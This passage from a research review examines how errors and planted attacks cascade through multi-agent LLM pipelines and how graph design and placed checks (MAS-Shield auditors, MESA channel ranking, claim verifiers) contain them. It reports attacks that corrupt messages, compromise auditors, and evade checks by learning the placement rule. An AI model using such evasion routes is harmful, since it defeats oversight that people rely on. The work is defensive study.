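Agents also tended to keep natural errors. They responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind the old plan. By contrast, when a researcher alters a message in transit, the sender's belief may still be correct, and the sender may contradict the altered message in a later round.

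#### Early in the run is not the same as upstream

Of the 95 runs, 88 came from Who&When. In those runs, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. There are three reasons to be cautious about taking this as strong evidence that early errors are more dangerous than later ones.

The annotators had to choose the earliest fault that led to the failure, which pushes the median towards the start. The study also included only failed runs, so early errors that agents corrected are missing, and the data can't show what share of early errors survive.

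An agent that acts early also isn't necessarily upstream in the graph. Many of the runs came from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator repeatedly sends work to agents that browse the web, open files, write code or run commands. Any of these agents can act early and then act again later. The clearest upstream faults came from another system, CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team for each task. In 10 of its 59 runs, the manager gave the team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the other agents never worked on the real question.

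### Which agents get the blame?

The Who&When data come from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They cover 184 failed runs, and three experts named the agent and step responsible for each failure. The paper defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and counts the earliest if a run has several. In the Magentic-One runs, the experts blamed the web-browsing agent most often, not the orchestrator at the hub.

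This doesn't contradict the experiments in which a faulty hub did more harm than a faulty worker. Those experiments gave every position the same fault, whereas the web-browsing agent may have made more mistakes. It has a difficult job, and it may act more often than other workers.

Some of the experts' blame labels are also doubtful. In 25 Magentic-One runs, the harness supplied the final answer after a content filter stopped the orchestrator. Wang and colleagues point out that the experts blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of these runs, mostly the web-browsing agent. An earlier mistake by the blamed agent may have caused some of these runs to fail anyway, but the labels don't record that no agent wrote the final answer.

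#### How reliable are the labels?

The experts inferred the decisive errors by reading the records, not by correcting each suspected step and rerunning the system. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, depending on the expert, and settled these cases by discussion. Their guidelines, reproduced in *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also departed from the formal definition. They required the experts to choose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, and to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

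Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One labels and considered 14 uncertain. In 7 cases they found no clear error at the labelled step, and in 5 they could not clearly divide the blame between agents. In one example, the orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and that agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In uncertain cases like these, a count of hub and worker faults depends on the annotator's judgement. GPT-5 named the same step as the experts in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

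For 88 runs, Wang and colleagues compared the error origin their LLM annotator chose with the decisive step experts chose. The two matched in 40 runs. The annotator's origin was earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that an agent later acted on. It was later in 11, mostly because agents had repaired the error the experts labelled and a different one caused the failure. Humans haven't systematically checked the annotator's choices, so a disagreement doesn't show which label is right.

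Part of the problem is that Who&When records what agents wrote but not everything they read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this made at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failed runs with complete inputs and had experts label them, but the experts still disagreed on some. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

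#### The rule decides whether blame falls early or late

Even consistent annotators would blame different positions under different rules. Suppose the range researcher wrongly reports 420 kilometres and the bus reviewer, whose job is to check the figures, misses the error. Wang and colleagues would place the origin at the researcher, where the error entered, whereas Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewer, because the run was still recoverable until then. Counts based on Chen and colleagues' rule will therefore attribute more failures to agents near the output, even if the runs are identical.

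*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 benchmark paper, accepts that one failure can have several valid explanations, involving different agents. Repair attempts by Ma and colleagues support this view. The researchers changed the orchestrator's plan or instructions at a suspected point of failure, reran the system from there, and found that several different changes could each fix the same run. About 18% of their attempts on the Who&When tasks succeeded.

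Fixing a failure by changing the orchestrator doesn't prove that the orchestrator caused it, because a better instruction can also work around a worker's weakness. Improving a worker can also make changes to the orchestrator more effective. After the researchers gave the web-browsing agent a way to jump to the bottom of a page and improved how it handled PDF files, changes to the orchestrator could solve three tasks that such changes had not solved before.

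Where a failure appears is also an unreliable guide to its source. *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, a 2025 study of workflows built on commercial-style platforms, found that in 32% of cases the failure appeared in a different component from the one that caused it. In more than 10%, the two were separated by over 40% of the workflow's length.

#### Labels from planted errors

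Newer work relies on reruns instead of the experts' judgement. *ReplayRCA*, a 2026 benchmark, uses the outcome of a replayed run as its label. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failures, each produced by planting one error in a successful run. Its creators kept only errors that turned success into failure, so the responsible agent and step are known (*ReCast*, 2026).

That selection leaves out how many errors were planted at each position, which readers need to compare positions. If 90 of 100 errors planted at the reviewer caused a failure but only 30 of 100 planted at the planner did, the data would include the 120 failures but not the 80 harmless errors. Readers could not tell whether the reviewer's position was more dangerous or the researchers had planted more errors there. If the researchers published the number of attempts at each position, the same method would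 test the effect of position directly.

### From small graphs to deployed systems

The risk from a position depends on how often faults start there and how likely they are to reach the output. Experiments with planted faults measure only the second factor, while failure records reflect both together.

The bus pipeline shows how much the two can differ. Suppose each researcher makes an error in 10% of runs because it reads messy web pages, and each of the other agents makes one in 2%. The contagion model, with an adoption rate of 0.5, gives the chance that an error from each agent reaches the output.

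| Agent | Chance of an error | Chance that it reaches the output | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2% | 0.29 | 0.6% |
| Each researcher | 10% | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| Writer | 2% | 0.5 | 1% |
| Reviewer | 2% | 1 | 2% |

A researcher is the largest single source of wrong briefings, even though a given error is least dangerous there. A developer who relied only on planted faults would look first at the reviewer. With only failure counts, the developer might think that errors spread most easily from the researchers.

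Small graphs are useful for finding mechanisms, such as the effect of re-grounding, but much less useful for choosing between measures of position. In a star, the hub has the highest degree, betweenness and closeness, so finding that the hub is the most dangerous position supports all three measures equally. To find out which measure predicts harm, researchers would need irregular graphs in which different agents rank first on different measures.

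Using the same model in every position makes small experiments easier to interpret, but it leaves out the risk that comes from mixing models. Developers of a deployed pipeline may put a cheap model in the worker positions and a strong one at the hub. A fault could then spread differently because of the models, even if the graph stayed the same. Putting the cheap model at the hub and the strong one in the worker positions could make the hub more dangerous than it appears in any test that uses a single model.

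Deployed agents also affect one another through files and other shared systems, which an experiment on messages alone misses. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each started from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the code left by earlier repairs. Correcting a false message would not have repaired that code, so a researcher measuring the effect of position in such a system would have to restore the files as well as the messages before planting the same fault at another agent.

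## Can the communication graph be designed to limit cascades?

Developers can try to contain errors by changing which agents read one another's output, but studies disagree about whether to add or remove links. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that densely connected graphs let planted errors through more often than sparse ones. *ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that groups with more links kept more of their accuracy when agents failed at random. Earlier results are also split. Errors quickly saturated the densely connected graphs that Xie and colleagues tested, but Chataigner and colleagues' fully connected voting groups resisted up to three replaced responses.

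### When should extra links help?

Much of the disagreement can come from how agents combine conflicting messages. Extra links should spread errors under simple contagion, where one message is enough, but can dilute them under threshold contagion, where a large enough share of sources must agree. Suppose the bus writer accepts a figure if at least 30% of its sources report it. If one researcher wrongly reports 420 kilometres, the figure gets into the briefing when the writer reads two researchers (50% support) but not when it reads four (25% support).

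Extra sources dilute an error like this only if the writer requires a certain share of its sources to repeat a figure before accepting it. If the writer instead accepts any figure that two sources repeat, adding sources makes it more likely that two will repeat the wrong one. To dilute the error, the extra sources also have to be mostly right and independent of one another.

The spread of errors depends on where the links go as well as how many there are. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) explains that long-range links speed up simple contagion but may not speed up threshold contagion, because each link provides only one exposure. In a clustered graph, where an agent's neighbours also read one another, an error can reach the same agent from several sides. With the same number of links, clustering should therefore help an error spread if it needs several endorsements and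 slow it if it needs only one.

### How LLM agents respond to several sources

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured which rule agents follow. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston and told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim. The model's probability of accepting the claim followed an S-shaped curve as that number increased, as threshold contagion predicts. For a plausible claim, the probability reached 50% when three expert peers or about nine unreliable ones had accepted it.

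However, the prompt could change the rule. Agents whose prompts described them as credulous adopted a claim from a single peer, while those described as highly sceptical never adopted it. The same model can therefore produce simple contagion in one pipeline and threshold contagion in another.

Banerjee and Moghaddas then simulated networks of 30 agents with the same average number of links. Claims of borderline plausibility reached 67% of agents in a clustered ring and 43% in a nearly random network. Clustering also increased the spread with a second model, Mistral-7B, and with claims about commuting times. Once all the agents believed a claim, they kept believing it after the researchers removed the permanent believers that had helped establish it. Removing the original source of an error may therefore achieve little once the error has spread.

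These tests leave open whether extra links dilute errors. The agents were always told about ten peers, and the simulation converted the share of an agent's neighbours that believed the claim into a number out of ten. This assumes that the threshold depends on the share of neighbours who believe the claim, not on how many do. The peers who had not accepted the claim were also silent, whereas agents in a real pipeline may contradict it.

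Thresholds measured in people may be a poor substitute for thresholds measured in LLM agents. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025) reports that, before supporting a new policy or technology, LLM agents needed a smaller fraction of others to have adopted it than human subjects did.

### The same graphs with two ways of trusting neighbours

A direct test of the explanation is to keep the graph fixed and change how agents treat messages. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, using groups of four strong agents, two weak ones and an attacker that gave poor answers and claimed complete confidence in them. Under the stated-confidence method of Zheng and colleagues, agents favoured answers from neighbours that claimed to be confident. Under Lee and colleagues' own method, each agent scored its neighbours' answers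 itself, discarded up to three that scored below its own, and then revised its answer. The table shows the share of all seven agents that ended with the right answer.

| Task | Stated confidence, sparser graph | Stated confidence, fully connected | Own scoring, sparser graph | Own scoring, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 54% | 46% | 63% | 62% |
| Commonsense reasoning | 40% | 35% | 48% | 49% |
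| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 21% | 0% | 61% | 59% |

Extra links did harm when agents trusted stated confidence, because a single message could persuade an agent and the fully connected graph delivered the attacker's message to everyone. The extra links made little difference when agents scored the answers themselves, and they did not clearly help in either case.

If agents discard messages, the graph needs spare links. Lee and colleagues use a condition called r-robustness to specify how many. A graph is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. If each agent has at most F unreliable neighbours and discards up to F answers, the graph should be (F + 1)-robust. After discarding, every agent then still has a neighbour's answer to use, and at least one agent can still reach all the others.

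A star or a chain fails this condition even for F = 1. Two workers in a star, or the two ends of a chain, have only one neighbour each, and discarding that neighbour's answer would leave them with no input from other agents. Meeting the condition keeps agents connected but does not ensure that they score answers correctly. All the graphs in the experiments met it, so the experiments did not measure how much accuracy a group would lose by violating it.

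### Errors and corrections use the same links

Removing links can also stop good ideas from spreading. To measure both effects, Shen and colleagues had six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answer exam questions. They made one agent at a time give a wrong answer and checked whether the final answer changed from right to wrong. Their measure for agent i, CAPEᵢ, is 1 if the interference changes whether the final answer is correct and 0 if it doesn't. They combine the results for all N agents into a score for the graph:

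TCTE = (1/N) × the sum of CAPEᵢ / √dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the number of links that agent i has.

In one experiment, researchers began with a fully connected graph and removed links at random until only a chain remained. On 500 questions that the system had originally answered correctly, the score for planted errors was highest in the fully connected graph and up to 19% lower in the chain. On 500 questions that it had answered incorrectly, the researchers planted the right answer, and the score for these corrections was 10.5% higher in the fully connected graph than in the chain. When nothing was planted, accuracy was highest at an intermediate density of links.

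Dividing by √dᵢ hides much of the effect of density. Each agent in the fully connected graph has five links and a weight of 0.45, while the average weight in the chain is 0.80. If every agent were equally likely to change the answer and the percentages are relative changes, the fully connected graph would pass on errors about 2.2 times as often as the chain and corrections about twice as often. Because these factors are nearly equal, the better graph would depend on whether agents more often introduce mistakes or improvements.

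Another of their tests fits poorly with the advice to avoid dense graphs. When they put a hostile prompt into one agent, sparse graphs such as chains and trees had large losses of up to 11.8%. This may be because the damage in a chain depends heavily on which agent the attacker controls, whereas TCTE averages over all positions.

#### How EIB-Learner builds a graph

Shen and colleagues conclude that reliable agents should have many links and error-prone agents should have few. They built a program, EIB-Learner (Error-Insight Balanced Learner), to design such a graph for each question.

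EIB-Learner first turns the agents' roles and the question into lists of numbers. Two graph neural networks, which update each agent's numbers using those of its neighbours, then process the lists. One network treats the agents as a chain, to represent the suppression of errors, and the other treats them as fully connected, to represent the spread of good ideas. Each network gives every possible link a score between 0 and 1. A smaller network reads the question and chooses two weights that add up to 1, which EIB-Learner uses to combine the scores:

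M = α(dense) × M(dense) + α(sparse) × M(sparse).

If a link scores 0.9 in the dense view and 0.3 in the sparse view, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, its combined score is 0.66. EIB-Learner then includes the link with that probability. During training, it tries graphs on 40 or 60 questions and becomes more likely to produce graphs that lead to correct answers.

With GPT-4o agents, EIB-Learner's graphs averaged 91.4% accuracy over six benchmarks. G-Designer, the best earlier design method, averaged 90.0%, random graphs 85.3%, chains 84.5% and fully connected graphs 82.2%. The lead over G-Designer is small on some benchmarks, and on one it is about three of 153 exam questions. Under the hostile prompt, EIB-Learner's accuracy fell by 1.24%.

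Removing the dense view lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks from 91.1% to 87.5%, and removing the sparse view lowered it to 89.3%. Spreading good ideas therefore seems to have helped ordinary accuracy more than suppressing errors did. EIB-Learner learns from whether the final answers are correct, not from planted errors, so these results cannot confirm that the sparse view works by suppressing errors.

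### Why random failures favour more links

The ResMAS experiments used a kind of fault that extra links should dilute. In each of three rounds, every agent had the same probability p of giving a random answer, independently of the others, and the group then took a majority vote. If F(p) is the group's accuracy at error rate p, its resilience is

R = (1/F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp.

A group's resilience is its average accuracy over all error rates, divided by its accuracy without faults. Zhou and colleagues estimated it from six error rates between 0 and 1. In 30 random graphs of agents working on chess problems, resilience generally rose with the number of agents and the number of links.

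Random answers seldom agree, and an agent that fails in one round may recover in the next. Such faults rarely produce a wrong majority, so reading more of the other agents' answers helps. A persistent false claim that agents repeat to one another would be a harder test.

A system can also be resilient without being accurate. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a ten-agent system has a resilience of 0.81 but solves only 41% of the chess problems. The measure divides by fault-free accuracy, so a system that is inaccurate even without faults can score well if faults don't lower its accuracy much.

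#### How ResMAS generates a graph

Measuring the resilience of one graph can take hours, so Zhou and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict it. Given a graph and a problem, the network predicts whether the group of agents will answer correctly at each of five error rates. On test data, 86% of its predictions were right.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write out graphs. It first learned the format from random examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded graphs with high predicted resilience and penalised those that broke the limits on agents and links. The reward also included a bonus for using more of the permitted links, so the generator's preference for links comes partly from the reward design. In a second stage, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each agent's prompt using cases in which its neighbours had corrected or misled it.

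Zhou and colleagues compared ResMAS with four other methods on mathematics, general knowledge and chess. They tested groups of 10, 15 and 20 agents, with three limits on the number of links for each group size. ResMAS had the highest resilience in all 27 combinations, on average about 0.03 above the best alternative. Removing either the graph design or the prompt rewriting reduced resilience, so the lead does not come from the graph alone.

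Tripling the permitted links while keeping the number of agents fixed raised the resilience of ResMAS's finished designs by only 0.006 on average, and lowered it in three of nine cases. Doubling the agents from 10 to 20 raised it by about 0.03. The placement of links may have mattered more than their number. In one example with ten agents and ten links, ResMAS produced a ring, while G-Designer concentrated links on one agent and left others isolated.

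### A second path around a fault

A single extra link can help greatly if it goes around the fault. *When Messages Go Wrong* studied messages that arrived late, incomplete, outdated or corrupted, or never arrived. Its three graphs differed as follows:

- In the sequential graph, a planner instructed a worker, whose evidence passed through a verifier to a decision agent.
- The "flat" graph was the same chain with an additional link that took the worker's evidence straight to the decision agent.
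- In the hierarchical graph, a supervisor instructed the worker and received its evidence directly.

The researchers ran the graphs on 100 tasks from five areas, including web administration and software repair. In a matched set of runs with faults, the sequential graph failed 94.6% of the time, the hierarchical graph 94.7%, and the flat graph 32.1%.

Nearly all the difference came from faults at the handoff of evidence. If the message from the worker to the verifier was lost, the second link still delivered a clean copy to the decision agent, which raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points. If the fault occurred before the worker had produced the evidence, the graphs' success rates differed by less than one point. In a smaller follow-up test, the flat graph succeeded in all 18 runs when its second path was clean and in none when the fault reached both paths.

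The experiment therefore supports adding a route with independent access to good information, not making graphs denser in general. If the worker had written 420 kilometres, both links would have carried the wrong figure. The failure rates also depend on strict scoring. Some tasks required the expected evidence as well as the right answer, and in one case the system gave the expected answer but failed because evidence was missing.

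The second path was much better at preventing obvious failures than unnoticed ones. In the sequential graph, 17.6% of all runs continued without an immediate warning and then failed, compared with 16.6% in the flat graph. Because the flat graph failed less often overall, these silent failures made up about half of its failures.

#### Changing the graph or changing the model

The study also compared changing the graph with changing the model across 1,408 sets of matched conditions. Switching to the flat graph turned 19% to 27% of failed runs into successes, while switching among DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B did so for only 0.2% to 4.5%. The two changes mostly helped different runs.

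A better model often can't reconstruct evidence that never reached it, so delivery faults are a reason to change the graph rather than the model. The comparison is weak evidence about false claims that arrive intact, because a better model might notice the mistake. It also covers only three models, and the flat graph was built with a path that avoided some of the planted faults.

### Can a graph be both accurate and resistant to spread?

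Niu and colleagues ask when a fixed number of agents can have enough links to be accurate but few enough to stop errors from multiplying. To model accuracy, they assume that each agent takes a majority vote of its own signal and one signal from each neighbour. All signals are independent and have the same probability p of being right. To reach a target accuracy, every agent then needs at least k* neighbours.

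For errors, they assume simple contagion with two-way links. Let τ be the exposure that a link delivers while the sender has the error, and q the probability that an exposed agent adopts the error and passes it on. The early growth factor is

R = qτρ(A),

and errors tend to multiply if R is above 1. In a graph with two-way links, ρ(A) is at least the average number of neighbours, which is at least the minimum number. Every sufficiently accurate graph therefore has

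R ≥ qτk*.

If qτk* is 1 or more, no graph can meet both requirements. If it is below 1, the best choice is a connected graph in which every agent has exactly k* neighbours, if one exists. Giving a few hubs extra links would raise ρ(A) without helping the agents with the fewest sources.

Niu and colleagues work through a case with 32 agents, in which each signal is right 65% of the time and the target accuracy is 90%. Each agent then needs at least 16 neighbours. With τ = 0.12, the result depends on how readily agents adopt the error.

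| Probability of adoption, q | R with 16 neighbours each | R when fully connected | Graphs that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | Any with at least 16 neighbours per agent |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 1.24 | Those that also have ρ(A) below 25, such as regular graphs with 16 to 24 neighbours |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 2.48 | None |

A star fails in every row because its workers have only one neighbour each and stay at 65% accuracy.

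Staying below the threshold reduces the risk of a large cascade but does not eliminate it. With q = 1/3, the error reached at least seven agents in 4.6% of simulations with 16 neighbours and 19.6% with 30. Density has no effect on R if each sender's total influence is fixed.

The theorem's main weakness is that it assumes agents follow two different rules. They go with the majority of their sources when no error has been planted, but a single message can infect them when an error has been planted. If they used the majority rule in both situations, links to correct agents would also protect them from the error, and the conflict between accuracy and safety could be much smaller. The numbers in the worked case are illustrative and were not measured on LLM agents.

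### Does searching for a robust graph pay?

Bu and colleagues found no benefit from searching for robust graphs. They tested 30 topologies on 50 mathematics problems each. One search looked for graphs that kept their accuracy under faults, another considered only ordinary accuracy, and a third method chose graphs at random. In a separate test, the chosen graphs kept the following shares of their fault-free accuracy.

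| How the graphs were chosen | Share of accuracy kept under faults |
|---|---|
| Search for robustness | 98.5% |
| Search for accuracy alone | 99.0% |
| Random choice | 99.1% |

Among graphs of equal cost, the two searches chose the same one. Choosing a graph at random did slightly better than either search, but Bu and colleagues report no margins of error, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

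The result is only weak evidence that topology doesn't matter. Every selected graph kept nearly all its accuracy, so a search had little to improve. In four of the 30 topologies, the planted fault never reached another agent. The tests used only one model and one set of graphs, and they did not include the fault that caused large losses in Bu and colleagues' four-stage pipeline.

They also tried to predict robustness from a path-based score related to Katz centrality. For reasoning errors, the score had a moderate rank correlation, with a magnitude of 0.50, with how much accuracy the graphs retained. A much simpler rule based on closeness to the output reached 0.49. For injected noise and agents that drifted from their roles, the path-based score had almost no correlation with the results. Another reason to try simple options first is that, in Shen and colleagues' comparison, two earlier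 design methods balanced errors and corrections no better than random graphs of moderate density.

A graph chosen to limit one kind of fault may be poor at limiting another. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measured how often agents completed harmful tasks. In one setting, agents in a chain did so in 42.5% of cases, compared with 17.5% in a star and 20.6% in a mesh. In another, the mesh was safest, possibly because each agent could see the whole goal and recognise that it was harmful.

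### What does a redesign cost?

In a fully connected group of n agents, each round involves n(n − 1) messages. Twenty agents therefore exchange 380 messages per round, but only 60 if each reads messages from just three others. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) gives the same scaling for token use, which grows with the square of the number of agents under full connection, but in proportion to their number when each has a fixed limit on neighbours.

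Shen and colleagues measured the cost in practice with nine GPT-3.5 agents answering 1,000 exam questions.

| Graph | Accuracy without planted faults | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 65.1% | 126 minutes | $15.38 |
| Fully connected | 62.7% | 236 minutes | $31.67 |
| EIB-Learner | 67.8% | 142 minutes | $17.02 |

Full connection took roughly double the time and cost of a chain, and its accuracy was lower. Since these graphs have no loops, the fully connected agents still had to work in order, and later agents had more to read. EIB-Learner cost about 11% more than the chain and took about 12% longer.

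Filtering and design also require extra computation. Lee and colleagues' method needs n(1 + 2T) model calls per question for n agents and T rounds, which is 91 calls for seven agents and six rounds. Training ResMAS's generator took about 12 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, although developers can reuse the generator for other tasks. Rewriting the prompts for a new task took up to about 22 minutes and cost up to about $0.90.

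Designing for faults can also reduce accuracy when nothing goes wrong. When Zhou and colleagues trained ResMAS to maximise ordinary accuracy instead of resilience, accuracy rose and resilience fell slightly. A developer who expects few faults may therefore prefer the graph with the higher ordinary accuracy. If the main risk is that a later agent loses access to the original problem, giving one stage the problem again takes less work than designing a new graph.

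## At which positions should checks be placed?

Suppose a developer can't change the communication graph and can check only a few messages. A check might be a second model that reads a message, a search of a trusted record or a person who approves an action. A check's value depends on how many harmful errors pass through its position, how easy they are to recognise there and whether they have already caused damage.

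### One check in the bus pipeline

In the bus pipeline, about 11.1% of briefings are wrong at the error rates used earlier (10% for each researcher and 2% for each other agent) and an adoption rate of 0.5. The table shows the effect a single check would have if it caught 80% of the errors in the text it read. The writer counts as the hub because every researcher's notes pass through it.

| Position of the check | Share of briefings with an error that passes through it | Reduction in wrong briefings |
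|---|---|---|
| First handoff (the planner's plan) | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| Hub (the writer's draft) | 9.1% | 7.3 points |
| Final output (after the reviewer) | 11.1% | 8.9 points |

If checks have the same detection rate at every position, a check at the first handoff can never catch more errors than a check on the draft, because any planner error that reaches the briefing also passes through the draft. A check on the final output catches more errors than one at the hub only because it also catches the reviewer's own errors.

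Detection rates are unlikely to be equal, though. In Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline, errors became harder to catch as later agents used them in calculations. If a check on the draft catches 80% of errors, a check on the final briefing has to catch at least 66% to do as well. An early check also keeps later agents from building on the error. Early checks are most attractive when faults tend to start early, as in Bu and colleagues' pipeline, where re-grounding the first stage after the fault achieved most of the recovery.

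A final check can also come too late. If the writer can publish on the town's website, the check has to come before the writer publishes, however good the reviewer is.

### Choosing agents by centrality

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-Shield*, choose which agents to check from the graph alone. They divide each agent's degree, betweenness and closeness by scaling factors and add the three results:

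S(i) = D(i) + B(i) + C(i).

The system then audits the highest-scoring agents, which were the top 30% in the experiments. Three small models, called sentries, read each audited output and vote to pass or escalate it. If any sentry votes to escalate, a panel of larger models decides by majority vote. When an audited output is sound, the system skips the agents upstream of it. When the output is faulty, the system works backwards through them to find the source.

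In the bus pipeline, 30% of the six agents is about two, and the score selects the planner and the writer. The reviewer ranks last, although no later agent can correct its errors. The sum of the three measures is higher for agents that spread errors and agents that others' errors pass through, but it ignores how close an agent is to the output.

The main tests used six working agents, one of them malicious, and six auditors. Attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 21.4 percentage points, and MAS-Shield restored 19.8 of those points. Without an attack, MAS-Shield added 14% to the running time, compared with 48% for majority voting. The sentries alone raised false alarms on 11% to 13% of harmless cases, and the panel reduced this to 2% to 3%.

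An attacker can also take over a checker. When a single judge worked with the attacker, accuracy on commonsense questions fell to between 49% and 60%, below the 65% to 69% with no defence. When the compromised auditor was chosen at random from the six, accuracy with a single judge stayed at 83% to 86%.

### Choosing messages by what the system relies on

*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) ranks message channels instead of agents, so a developer can check what the range researcher sends to the writer without checking everything else the writer reads. Its score combines eight measures.

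- Three raise the score of a channel that is hard to bypass. They are the share of shortest paths that use it, the lack of a short alternative route and the lack of any alternative route.
- Three lower the score when the sender or receiver has many links, on the assumption that such agents have more opportunities to compare information.
- Two come from running ordinary tasks. One removes the channel and the other replaces its messages with empty filler, and each measures how much accuracy falls.

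MESA ranks the channels by each of the eight measures and averages the rankings with equal weight. It needs no examples of attacks, but in a pipeline with ten channels, the last two measures require 20 extra runs of every test task.

MAS-Shield treats an agent with a high degree (many connections) as more important to check, while MESA treats the channels around such an agent as less critical. MAS-Shield's approach can be right in a star graph, and MESA's in a fully connected graph.

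Li and colleagues tested the ranking mainly on a customer-service system that decided whether to approve refunds, exchanges and repairs. Different agents held the customer's records, the company's policy and the authority to act. The researchers replaced the messages in one channel at a time with plausible but false ones and counted how many previously correct decisions became wrong. The fifth of channels with the most successful attacks accounted for 59% of the total, so the choice of which channels to check could make a large difference.

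### Does choosing by position beat choosing at random?

Both studies include the necessary comparison with the same number of checks placed at random. The table gives MAS-Shield's accuracy under attack on commonsense questions.

| Topology | No checks | Random agents | Highest scores | All agents | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 68.7% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 91.1% | 5.1 points |
| Tree | 65.3% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 90.2% | 2.9 points |
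| Chain | 67.9% | 87.7% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 2.9 points |
| Cycle | 65.4% | 87.2% | 87.6% | 87.4% | 0.3 points |
| Fully connected | 68.8% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.4% | 0.1 points |

The pattern is plausible, since centrality cannot guide placement where all agents are equally central. However, the gains are reported without margins of error, and randomly placed checks recovered 74% to 96% of the accuracy lost to the attack. That is surprisingly high, because two agents drawn at random from six include the attacker only a third of the time. Checking an agent that the attacker has misled may be enough to reveal the problem. If so, having some checks matters much more than where they are placed.

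MESA's gain over random selection was larger. The next table shows what share of all successful attacks began on the selected channels.

| Budget | Random channels | Graph measures only | All eight measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of channels | 15.5% | 16.9% | 33.9% |
| 20% of channels | 22.0% | 24.9% | 42.9% |

Random selection exceeds 10% in the first row because the budget rounds up to a whole channel, and a five-agent chain has only four channels. With the same budget, a selection made with full knowledge of the attack results would have covered 39.6%, so MESA came fairly close to the best possible choice.

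But position contributed little to this gain. The six graph measures beat random selection by only 1.4 and 2.9 points, and nearly all the rest of the gain came from the two measures based on running the system. In a separate test with weights fitted to attack data, the two run-based measures scored 0.641 on their own and 0.630 with the graph measures added, while the graph measures alone scored 0.473. MESA is therefore stronger evidence for placing checks on the messages a system is found to rely on than for placing them by centrality.

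Choosing the right channel helps only if the check there works. Li and colleagues added a detector that withheld any message the receiver's other evidence did not support. On the 20% of channels that MESA ranked highest, it prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% on randomly chosen channels. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (21% to 44% and 0% to 29%) because the test covered only ten combinations of model and topology. Even on all channels, the detector prevented only 34.0% of attacks. It also blocked harmless messages, which reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks. Accuracy was 93.3% with MESA's selection, 97.4% with random selection and 90.9% with checks on every channel.

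MESA's advantage over random selection shrank to just 1.2 points in a software-development system. Every agent could read the full specification, so no single channel carried information that the receiver couldn't get elsewhere. In two random graphs with many alternative routes, the ranking was only weakly related to attack success.

#### An attacker who knows the ranking

If checks are placed by a fixed rule, an attacker can work out which channels to avoid. In three sparse topologies, Li and colleagues protected two channels while an attacker corrupted three.

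| Protected channels | Attacker knows the ranking but not the defence | Attacker also knows how the defence chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Two at random from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |
| Two at random from all channels | 14.7% | 55.0% |

Choosing which channels to check at random from a short list of important ones reduced protection against the first attacker slightly and increased it against the second by more. Even so, an attacker who knew the rule succeeded almost half the time.

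Many of these attacks assume that the attacker can alter messages between internal agents. When the attacker could use only channels that outsiders might realistically influence, protecting the highest-ranked channel reduced attack success from 16.3% to 10.4% in the star and from 5% to 3% in the chain, but did not change it in the ring, the mesh or a hybrid graph.

### Checking individual claims

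Xie and colleagues place a program between the agents to check the claims in each message. The program splits a message into single statements and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on statements that follow from the record and returns any that contradict it to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a statement, what happens depends on which of three settings is in use.

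- The fastest setting, Speed, forwards the statement with a label saying that it is uncertain.
- Balanced verifies it against outside evidence if it comes from a hub, which here means an agent that combines, summarises or decides. Otherwise, Balanced treats it as Speed does.
- Strict verifies every uncertain statement.

Averaged over three frameworks and three kinds of attack, the final output was uninfected in 89% of runs with Speed, 93% with Balanced and 94% with Strict. They used an average of about 21,000, 31,000 and 58,000 tokens, respectively, per usable, uninfected result. Hub-only verification seems to provide nearly as much protection as Strict with about half the tokens, but results differ widely between frameworks. The table covers attacks that presented the false claim as company policy. Each cell gives the share of runs with a usable, uninfected result, then the tokens used per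 such result.

| Framework | Speed | Balanced | Strict |
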